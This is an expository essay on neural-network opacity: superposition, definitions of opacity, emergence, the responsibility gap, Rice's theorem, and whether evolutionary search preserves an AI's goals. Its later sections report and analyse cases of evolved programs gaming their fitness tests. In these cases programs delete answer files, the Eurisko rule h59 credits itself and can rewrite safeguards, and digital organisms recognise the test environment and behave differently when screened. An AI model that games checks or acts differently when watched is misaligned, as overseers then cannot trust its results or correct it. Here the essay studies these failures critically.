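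They proposed that different modules would hold completely different kinds of thing, such as images and sentence structures, and that each representation would be spread out only within its own module. They described these representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A person may therefore be able to say roughly what each part of a network does and still be unable to read what is inside it.

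### More features than units

Quantities that are only spread across several units can be recovered fairly easily. Suppose one unit carries the sum of two quantities and another carries their difference. Each unit responds to both quantities, but adding the two units gives twice the first quantity, and subtracting them gives twice the second. This works because there are as many units as quantities. Recovery is harder when a layer stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a text being in French, but the term has no agreed definition beyond that.

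The simplest case has one unit and two features, each present in 5% of inputs. The unit's value is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. The next layer can recover the first feature by applying ReLU to this value and the second by applying ReLU to its negative. This fails only when both features are present, in 0.25% of inputs, because they cancel to 0 and the network detects neither. If the unit stored only the first feature, the network would miss the second in 5% of inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to show that sharing a unit helps only when features are rare. If each feature is present half the time, sharing produces as much total error as storing only one.

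Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would find such arrangements by itself. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic. They fed a small network a list *x* of artificial features, squeezed it into a shorter list *h*, and trained the network to restore the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the table of weights *W* is the direction in which feature *i* moves the hidden numbers. One experiment used two hidden numbers and five features, some of which counted more towards the error than others. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time,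 it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A formula for the same network without the ReLU shows what training has to balance. If Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, the error is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over pairs with i ≠ j.

The first part is the error from leaving features out. The second is interference, which arises whenever two directions are not at right angles, because one feature then looks like a small amount of the other. In this network, interference always adds at least as much error as representing an extra feature removes. A ReLU changes this by turning negative values into 0. If only one feature is present, interference between directions more than 90 degrees apart then adds no error, which is why opposite pairs appear first. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so the ReLU alone does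 not remove their interference. A negative offset can remove it, but also weakens the real signals.

If the directions of the five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with one corner on the first axis, the first hidden number responds to the features with strengths of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Someone who studied that number alone would see it react to all five. Unlike with the sum and the difference, no fixed combination of the two hidden numbers isolates a feature. To identify one, a reader has to know the directions and rely on few features being present at once. Hinton and colleagues found the same condition in 1986 for units that each cover a broad range of inputs. Such units pinpoint a feature accurately only if few features are close together.

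Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Some of it has since needed correction. Researchers had often taken units that respond to several unrelated things as a sign of superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) repeats the argument that when there are more features than units, features have to share units. But shared units don't imply that there are more features than units, as the sum and the difference show. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which several features ended up on the same unit, although there was room for all of them, because the random starting weights favoured it. They report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

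The neat shapes depend on the set-up. Features that tend to occur together can form clusters and rings instead. For equally important features, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial stage, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from a full stage, in which it stores them all. Evidence from language models also suggests that some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions, so the idea that each feature corresponds to one direction is at best partly right.

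The most direct attempt to connect the toy model with real ones is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). It argues that if a layer is *m* units wide and stores far more than *m* features, interference should make the error fall roughly as 1/*m*. Among openly available language models, the error fell as about 1/*m* to the power 0.91, which is close. But the analysis treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature, and examined superposition only in the final layer, which turns the network's activity into predictions. The result makes superposition more plausible as an account of that layer but doesn't show how earlier layers store information.

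### Units with one clear meaning

Some units are still easy to read. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has units in its early layers, called curve detectors, that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied them in detail. When an image that strongly activates one of these units is gradually rotated, the unit's response fades and the unit for the next orientation starts responding. Elhage and colleagues add that curve detectors appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision networks, which suggests that people aren't just imagining the pattern.

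That possibility is real, because people often decide what a unit means by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which such inputs formed coherent patterns for randomly chosen directions about as often as for actual units. The rotation test is better evidence because it checks a prediction about how the unit will respond to images it hasn't been shown before, and that prediction could have failed.

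Directions that involve many units can also have a clear meaning. In some networks that represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting the list for *man* from the list for *king* and adding the list for *woman* gives roughly the list for *queen*, as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues call this result famous but also mention a critic of it. They thought that units with one clear meaning were rare in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of the directions researchers have found in current language models have a much clearer single meaning than individual units do, and that some of these directions have been shown to affect behaviour.

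The toy model is consistent with both findings. When features are moderately rare, the most important ones tend to each get their own dimension, while the less important ones share. So a researcher who finds a few clean units has found something real, but can't assume that the unexamined units are equally clean.

### From thousands of weights to a trillion

Networks have also grown. LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998 for reading handwritten characters, had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Many developers of leading models don't publish the figure. At one number per second, reading through the stopping-distance network would take half a minute, LeNet-5 would take 17 hours, and Kimi K2 would take nearly 32,000 years.

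A computer could cope with the size of a network if every number had a clear meaning, but size is a more serious problem in combination with superposition. A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, while the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. One can draw all the directions for two units on a sheet of paper, but with thousands of units nobody can go through the candidates one by one. Researchers therefore use a further training procedure to look for the meaningful ones.

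## What it means for a system to be opaque

A system is opaque if people can inspect all its parts and still cannot say why it behaves as it does. The usual example is a trained neural network, but Koza's spiral formula and Thompson's circuit were also opaque when they first appeared. This definition doesn't specify who must be unable to explain the behaviour or what counts as an explanation, and philosophers disagree about both.

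### Secret, random, large and unpredictable systems

A system is secret if its owners don't let others see its parts. Publishing it ends the secrecy, but the system may remain just as opaque. Anyone can download the trillion numbers that make up Kimi K2, but having them isn't enough to explain why the model writes any particular sentence. Conversely, a bank's list of ten lending rules can be secret from its customers but clear to its staff.

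Opacity is also different from randomness. Nobody can predict a lottery draw, but anyone who has watched the balls tumble can explain why. In a neural network, chance affects the starting weights, and some systems also use it to pick among possible outputs. The opacity lies in the calculation between these steps, which gives the same result every time but is hard for people to read.

Size doesn't determine whether a system is opaque. A telephone directory is too long to memorize but easy to understand, while Hillis's best evolved sorting network has only 61 steps and he couldn't explain why it works.

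Opacity is most easily confused with unpredictability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had chosen a good move for every position themselves, it would have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. But they had good reason to expect its moves to lead towards winning positions, because they had built it to look for such moves. The output of Thompson's circuit, by contrast, was easy to predict, but he never fully found out how the circuit produced it.

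Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect any generally intelligent AI to be unpredictable in the way Deep Blue was, even if its programmers do everything right. Because people couldn't foresee each thing the system does, they would have to verify what it is trying to do. Opacity, unlike unpredictability, would make that harder to verify.

### Opaque to whom?

The most cited definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

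Whether a process is opaque in this sense depends on who is trying to understand it and when. A program can be clear to its author but opaque to its users, and it can become opaque to its author ten years later. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computer performs too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. He distinguishes this from large scientific projects in which people divide the work and no one person understands all of it.

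Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it isn't clear which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the complete state of a simulated climate on a given date, a scientist may well know them all. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, a simulation might not count as opaque.

The stopping-distance network illustrates the problem. The engineer could check all 20 multiplications with a calculator in a few minutes. She would then know every element of the calculation, but still not which weights, if any, have to do with the driver's reaction time. Beisbart also discusses a proposal by Durán and Formanek, who count a process as opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Their example is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which had to establish a property of more than 1,000 configurations.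 Under this definition, the small network would also count as transparent.

Beisbart suggests that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This is close to the definition at the start of this section but adds that opacity comes in degrees. A small network can be less opaque than a large one, and either can become less opaque as people learn more about it.

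How far opacity can be reduced depends on its cause. Philosophers have often traced it to limits in the people involved, such as a lack of technical skill, poor working practices or human nature. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has none of these causes. If that is right, some would remain even if engineers were more skilled and followed better practices.

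### Emergence

People often call the behaviour of a neural network emergent, which can sound like another way of calling it opaque. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) contains the most precise version of the idea. Bedau considers a system made of small parts, with a rule that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

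His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square block of four living cells, which never changes. Another pattern, the R pentomino, also starts with just five living cells, but it spreads irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel away across the grid. Does it grow forever? As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

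Bedau insists that weak emergence has nothing to do with human ignorance. A being with unlimited calculating power would simulate the R pentomino faster than we do, but would still have to simulate it. Weak emergence is therefore a fact about the system, whereas opacity depends on what people can understand. The R pentomino's behavior is weakly emergent but not very opaque, since anyone can point to a cell at any step and explain why it is alive. The two properties often occur together, though. Bedau concedes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey, and that it can hide a simpler explanation.

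Others define weak emergence differently. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds the condition that the large-scale features must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the details can capture them. This excludes features that nobody can derive in advance simply because they have no pattern. *Varieties of Emergence* defines a phenomenon as weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. This definition is closer to opacity because it depends on what somebody expects. But a system may remain opaque after it stops being surprising, since people who use a network every day get used to what it can do long before they understand how it does it.

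In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that the noun "emergence" explains nothing. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as when someone derives chemistry from the interactions of atoms, but he objects when people say "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as if this were an explanation. He argues that the description, taken literally, fits everything larger than a quark, and that someone who accepts it can make no new predictions about minds. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* counters that calling consciousness emergent conveys something that calling it a phenomenon does not.

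The reply has a point, at least about Bedau's version of emergence. The future of the four-cell block is not weakly emergent and that of the R pentomino apparently is, so the term separates some cases from others. But it only classifies them. Someone who learns that a network's behaviour emerges from its weights still lacks the specific model that Yudkowsky asks for, and a system is opaque when people lack such a model of it.

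### From coder to creator of software organisms

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias arranged the main programming techniques in a progression. At each step the programmer gives up some control, eventually changing from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

| Technique | What the programmer loses | What the programmer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural code | Nothing | Every statement, which she wrote and can explain, check and correct |
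| Logic programs and expert systems | Control over the order of the steps, because the system searches for deductions in its own way | Readable facts and rules |
| Neural networks | Readable contents, because only tests can reveal what the network has learned | The architecture, and the meaning of the inputs and outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | A finished product to test, because the system goes on learning in use | At best, a proof that its performance will approach an optimum |
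| Genetic algorithms | The choice of solution, which the search assembles | The symbols that make up a solution, and what they mean |
| Genetic programming | Even the choice of symbols, because a machine-made program comes between her and the solution | Almost nothing |
| Autonomous agents | Sight of the machine, which acts where she can't watch it | Perhaps a report of the fault, long afterwards |

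Matthias stresses that with neural networks, people can no longer see what information is there or what is *missing*. A reader can check that an expert system has no rule for a certain case, but a matrix of weights allows no comparable check.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions. Matthias imagines 16 lifts in a 90-storey tower, with software that adapts to the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and it should unlearn this when the conference ends. It can only do so by trying things out, so it will make some mistakes, which its designers can't eliminate and have to permit. Because the software keeps learning, a test shows only how it behaved on the day of the test.

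### The responsibility gap

Matthias drew a moral and legal conclusion from this. People can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else, and the operator who chose to use it is responsible if it works as described.

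Matthias argues that machines that change their own rules in use create a responsibility gap. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save its battery by galloping, then gallops through an apartment and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents perhaps could not have foreseen it. In such cases, he argues, nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility. Society could close the gap by giving up learning machines, but he considers this unrealistic because simpler programs can't do the same work.

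He does allow that a manufacturer who fails to warn buyers of the dangers may be responsible for selling the machine. This concession seems more important than he suggests, because someone who can't predict what a machine will do usually knows that she can't, and can decide on that basis whether to sell it. Several later replies similarly look for responsibility in the decision to use the machine.

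Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias covers only one kind of responsibility, culpability, and that the culpability gap existed before learning machines, since bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harms for which no individual was clearly to blame. AI adds new versions of the problem and makes it more visible. Technical opacity makes it harder to show that anyone intended, foresaw or controlled the outcome.

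The paper adds three further gaps. A doctor who relies on an unexplainable system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, which is a gap in moral accountability even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is to blame. A gap in public accountability opens when a government's decisions depend on private experts whose work citizens can't easily scrutinize. The third gap arises because engineers may not be aware of their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Of these, the doctor's case depends most directly on opacity. The paper expresses doubt that technical or legal fixes alone can close all four gaps, and it proposes designing whole systems of people and machines for "meaningful human control".

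Other replies try to close or dismiss the original gap. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) review many of them and find fault with nearly all. One reply is that if a machine's overall risk is tolerably low, the remaining harms are simply accidents. They object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong he commits. Another is that people who deploy a machine knowing it might go wrong have accepted the gamble. They object that someone who goes on holiday knowing that robberies happen is not responsible for being robbed. That comparison seems weak, because the traveller risks harm only to himself, while a company that deploys a machine puts others at risk. A third reply treats the machines like trained dogs, whose owners are already held responsible for what the dogs do.

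Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own solution is to assign responsibility in advance. They think only those who can respect others' rights, and be blamed for violating them, have a right to act freely. Machines can't, so a machine acts only under a right that its user lends it, and the user answers for what it does. This settles who is responsible but doesn't really answer Matthias, whose premise was that blame without control is unfair. The parents in his example have even less control over the robot's gait than Sony does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke do argue that the rule would indirectly push companies to make safer machines.

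### Fixing less and reading less

Matthias's argument about responsibility depends only on a loss of control and foresight. But he also orders techniques from those whose products are easy to read to those whose products he considers obscure, as if control and foresight always declined as obscurity increased. He says that genetic programming adds "an additional layer of obscurity" to that of neural networks, because the designer of a network at least fixes its architecture.

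In genetic programming, people choose a program's ingredients and know what each one means, and the search only determines how they are combined. With a neural network, people fix the structure, and training determines what its parts mean.

Any Prolog programmer can read the evolved program that checks whether an item is in a list. Nobody can read a neural network's weights that way, even though the network's designer has typically fixed more of its structure in advance.

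So there are two separate matters, how much of the design people controlled and how well they can read the result:

| | Easy to read | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| People fixed most of the design | The hand-written stopping-distance program | An old, tangled program whose authors have left |
| A search fixed most of the design | The evolved list program | Koza's spiral formula, a large trained network |

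In logic programming, programmers lose control over the order of steps, but the facts and rules remain just as readable, and Matthias says the loss is not a big problem. Reinforcement learning and autonomous agents raise the separate questions of whether a system changes after people have checked it and whether anyone is watching when it goes wrong. If engineers switch the learning off, the network is as easy or hard to study as any other of its kind.

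The distinction matters for safety because people can make up for a lack of control over the design if they can read the result. An engineer who didn't design an evolved formula can still read through it and reject it. If she controlled the design but can't read the product, she knows what she intended, but the product may be different.

### Four hard cases

At one line per second, somebody could read a million lines of hand-written code in under twelve days, but nobody could keep it all in mind. Such a program is probably opaque to everyone who works on it by Humphreys's definition, while by Beisbart's its opacity depends a lot on how it is organized. Suppose it overcharges a customer. If its programmers divided it into sensible, well-named parts, someone can trace the amount back to the faulty line and ignore nearly everything else, so the program is not very opaque. If they didn't, and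 nobody can ask them about it, the program may be opaque in much the same way as an evolved one.

A decision tree with thousands of branches is a clear example of a system that is large but not opaque. It consists of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount, and the answer to each determines the next. If all its paths are equally long, a tree with 4,096 possible endings needs only 12 yes-or-no questions per case, because 2¹² = 4,096. The whole tree would fill a book, but a person can follow the path to any one decision by reading those 12 questions. A computer can also list every ending that depends on a given question. However, the path doesn't explain why those particular facts should predict anything.

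If an evolutionary search found the stopping-distance formula, the engineer would recognize it at once. But she might instead get a short formula that fits her measurements for no reason she can see. She could follow the arithmetic behind each output and still not know why it matches the behaviour of cars. She can read the formula easily, but she doesn't know enough about cars to explain why it works. Astronomers were in a similar position with Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, for nearly 70 years before Newton explained it. Hillis's sorting network is more puzzling because it doesn't describe anything in the outside world. Whatever makes it sort is in its list of comparisons, and the network is opaque even though that list is short.

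In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter (drafted in 2011, published in 2014), a rejected loan applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because its machine-learning algorithm is never given an applicant's race. Yet the algorithm's approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

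Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm for assessing mortgage applications seems to discriminate by race, although it isn't given the applicants' race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or a product of directed evolution, they say, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, which represents probabilities explicitly, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas.

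The bank's defence shows the risk of relying on control over the design. The bank did control the inputs, but wrongly inferred from this what the algorithm could do with them. The applicants' test exposed the discrimination without anyone understanding the algorithm.

Further tests could also help explain a rejection. Suppose the application form records 30 yes-or-no facts. An auditor could change each fact in a rejected application, one at a time, in 30 tests. If a single fact such as an address is decisive, this would reveal it, even in a neural network. Testing every pair of changes takes another 435 tests. But if the algorithm infers race from a combination of many facts, the auditor doesn't know which combinations to try, and there are more than a billion possible applications. "Nearly impossible" may therefore be too strong if the proxy is simple, but about right if it is complicated.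 A decision tree could also spread such an inference over hundreds of branches, though the auditor could at least search them.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

The loan example is about how hard a system is to understand. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that it is mathematically impossible to predict whether an arbitrary computational system carries out a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that reliably multiply because they "deliberately use designs that they can understand". Similarly, civil engineers don't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30 tons; they only have to design one bridge that will. He contrasted these engineers with researchers who might keep adding working algorithms until they had an AI, much as natural selection produced humans, and believe it to be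 friendly without knowing how it works.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

For multiplication, the proof is short. Suppose there were a procedure that could always tell whether a program multiplies. Take any program *Q* and any input *x*, and write a new program *R* that does the following with two numbers *a* and *b*:

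1. Run *Q* on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Return *a* · *b*.

If *Q* stops when it runs on *x*, *R* multiplies. If *Q* runs forever, *R* never reaches the second step and returns nothing. We could therefore find out whether *Q* stops by applying the supposed procedure to *R*. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program and input. So the supposed procedure can't exist.

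The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't stop anyone from analysing a particular one. If *Q* just adds 2 and 2, anyone can see that *R* multiplies. A method can also work for a great many programs and return no answer for the rest. The theorem applies to hand-written programs as well as evolved ones, so by itself it is no reason to prefer the hand-written ones.

Many products of emergent methods aren't arbitrary programs in the sense that matters for Rice's theorem. A sorting network always finishes, and people can test one like Hillis's completely. An ordinary layered neural network also always finishes, and if its inputs have limited precision, there are only finitely many of them, so in principle one could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since even for grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, a number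 with almost 1,900 digits. The obstacle in that case is the number of inputs, not Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again if a network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, because such a system can act as a general-purpose computer.

The theorem also doesn't directly address friendliness, the property Yudkowsky cared about. Whether an AI harms people depends on what its outputs cause in the world, as well as on which outputs it gives for which inputs, and this hardly makes prediction easier.

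Yudkowsky's point about engineers is more convincing than the mathematics he attached to it. Engineers succeed because they know something specific about the system they will rely on, and a good score in a search usually doesn't provide enough of that knowledge. His engineers have it because they chose the design, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out getting it afterwards by studying a particular system that a search has produced.

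## Whether evolution preserves what its designers want

A team might study an AI thoroughly, be satisfied with its goals, and then use an evolutionary search to make it more capable. The team would copy the AI many times, mutate the copies, keep the ones that did best at some task, and repeat. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought blind mutation would eventually destroy any part of the AI's goals that the task didn't test.

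### An AI bred for chess

His example is a tournament in which the copies play chess and the winners reproduce. Suppose the original AI plays chess only because its programmers enjoy watching, and it would stop if they asked. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Selection acts only on what the fitness function measures, which here is success at chess.
2. Blind mutation has no foresight, so a change can damage something important without anything in the process registering the damage.
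3. A feature that doesn't help to win games is therefore unprotected. If it takes up computing time, a copy without it will play slightly better, and its loss will look like improved efficiency.
4. No test environment is as varied as the real world, so some features that matter there will never affect the score.
5. Given enough generations, blind evolution will remove those features.

In this example, the AI is likely to lose the connection between winning and the programmers' enjoyment. The connection matters only if the programmers wouldn't enjoy a win, for instance because they want to go home. If no game in the tournament tests this, an AI that only wants to win will score just as well without spending time thinking about the programmers. Yudkowsky expected any initial set of goals to collapse into "Win at chess".

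He thought a desire to reproduce would collapse in the same way, since winning is the only way to reproduce. He therefore rejected the common assumption that evolution automatically produces an instinct for self-preservation. The chess AI would learn to protect its pawns, but it would have no reason to protect its own memory, which no game threatens. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has since argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and finds his argument unconvincing as it stands. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such drives, because an AI that doesn't care whether it survives can still be dangerous if it has lost its reasons for stopping.

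The first premise is a little too simple, because padding spreads through populations of evolved programs although no fitness function rewards it. Selection acts on everything that affects the number of successful descendants, and the designers specify only part of that in the fitness function, which makes things worse for them. The third premise holds only if the feature shares no machinery with anything useful. If the AI used the same memory for chess openings and for its programmers' instructions, many mutations that damaged the memory would also make it lose games. The fourth is false for some narrow tasks, since 65,536 tests cover everything a sorting network for 16 numbers can do, but it is much more plausible for an AI that acts in the world.

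### How quickly an untested feature disappears

Two simple models show how strong the effect could be. In the first, the feature costs nothing and has no effect on the score, but in every generation there is a probability *u* that a mutation breaks it. The probability that it is still intact in one line of descent after *n* generations is

(1 − u)ⁿ

With *u* = 0.001 and *n* = 5,000, the length of Thompson's run, this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

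In the second model, there is no mutation, but carrying the feature lowers a program's fitness by 1%. Programs with the feature therefore leave 99 offspring for every 100 from an equal number of programs without it. Each generation multiplies the odds that a program has the feature by 0.99, so after 500 generations the odds are 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of their starting value, which is also about 0.7%.

| Generations | Free feature: chance that it is intact in one lineage | Feature that costs 1%: odds relative to the start |
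|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | practically 0 |

If 99% of the programs have the feature at the start, the odds that a program has it are 99 to 1. After 500 generations the odds are about 0.65 to 1, so 39% of the programs still have it. After another 500, about 0.4% do.

The first model assumes that the risk is the same in every generation and that no later mutation repairs the damage. The risk actually depends on the feature's size and on how much of the program changes at a time. The model also follows a single lineage. The expected share of intact programs in the whole population is also 0.7%. But the members of a small population are all close relatives, so usually nearly all of them have the feature or nearly none do.

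The second model assumes a population so large that chance hardly matters. It also assumes that a feature which slightly lowers a program's fitness score leaves it with slightly fewer offspring, but this depends on how the search selects parents. In a tournament between two otherwise equal programs, the one without the feature always wins, however small the difference in score. A program with the feature can win only if its opponent has it too, so if a share *p* of programs have the feature, *p*² will have it in the next generation. A share of 99% then falls to about 0.003% in ten generations. However, programs usually differ in many other ways, and these differences will often outweigh the feature's small effect.

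Neither model includes designers who notice what is happening and do something about it.

### Programs that scored well and did the wrong thing

There is good evidence that evolved programs often satisfy a fitness function without doing what its designers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who saw this happen.

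GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution, mutating the program and favouring the versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order. In another experiment, the researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and because the test gave full marks when they were missing, many programs that were clearly still broken got perfect scores.

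The sorting program is close to Yudkowsky's case. It already did something useful, at least sometimes, and the search removed that behaviour because the score didn't depend on it. GenProg did produce properly repaired programs once the researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours.

Sometimes the first correction isn't enough. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now did almost ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and as it turned over, the foot swung high into the air.

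In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. He included safety in the score by counting the mechanical stress on the aircraft and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force that would have been lethal on a real carrier but was too large a number for the simulator to store. The simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant zero stress and a perfect score.

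These cases don't tell us how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. They do say that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. The jumping creatures and the landing software support Yudkowsky's first premise, but they had no earlier good behaviour to lose. Only the sorting program shows a search removing something that was already there.

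### Sealing off the goals

Yudkowsky had no plans to use evolution, but he expected other people to, so he considered how they might protect an AI's goals. One option is to exclude the goal system from mutation.

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a "Worth" of up to 999. In a 1983 paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Lenat describes one of the first rules it produced, h59, which quickly reached nearly the highest possible value. At first nobody could see why, but whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't change it.

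Eurisko's changes were not completely blind, so adding a little intelligence to the mutations evidently doesn't solve this problem. Yudkowsky thought Lenat's solution would probably work for any AI in its early stages, but he didn't think it could last, because an AI that redesigns itself will eventually need to improve its goal system too.

Sealing off the goals protects their content, but their effect also depends on the rest of the system. An AI with a sealed rule against injuring people may still injure them if a mutation elsewhere stops it from recognizing people. Sealing also requires the AI to have a goal system as a separate part. Yudkowsky's planned AI would have had one, but nothing in Koza's spiral formula or a neural network's list of weights corresponds to a goal.

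### Evolving the parts separately

The team could instead evolve each component separately, with its own fitness function. If a mutation in the chess component interfered with the goal system, the component would no longer send and receive the right signals, so it should fail its own test. Testing a component also takes less computation than testing a complete AI, so the search could run faster.

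Yudkowsky considered evolving individual components less dangerous than evolving whole AIs but "still not Friendly". It reduces what the search can damage, but only if the components are actually isolated from each other. In Thompson's circuit, cells affected each other even without connecting wires. Software can enforce boundaries more strictly than a chip can, but somebody still has to write a fitness function that covers everything the other components need from the evolved one. This gets easier as the components get smaller and the method becomes more like ordinary design. That makes it safer, but evolution also contributes much less to the result.

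### Screening the mutations

A sufficiently advanced AI could run its own breeding tournament and inspect every mutation in advance. Yudkowsky argued that this would add little computation, because each test already involves running an entire AI. He suggested two screens, the first using a tenth of the available computing capacity and the second using all of it. The first should be good enough to catch every harmful change, and if any got past it, the project should stop. He reckoned that the second screen would stop a thousand harmful changes that the first had missed before one got past both, so the warning would almost certainly come before a disaster.

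This depends on how different the two screens are. Let *c* be the share of harmful changes getting past the first screen that also get past the second. The probability of a disaster without a warning is then *c*, which is about one in a thousand on Yudkowsky's figures. But both screens are the same AI with different amounts of computing power. If half the harmful changes that get past the first screen exploit a blind spot that more computing power doesn't remove, *c* is at least one half.

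The calculation also leaves out the possibility that selection favours changes that get past the screens. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria encountered this in an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from getting better at copying themselves so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

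The organisms' copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, which helped, but speeds continued to rise. The organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent during the run itself and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

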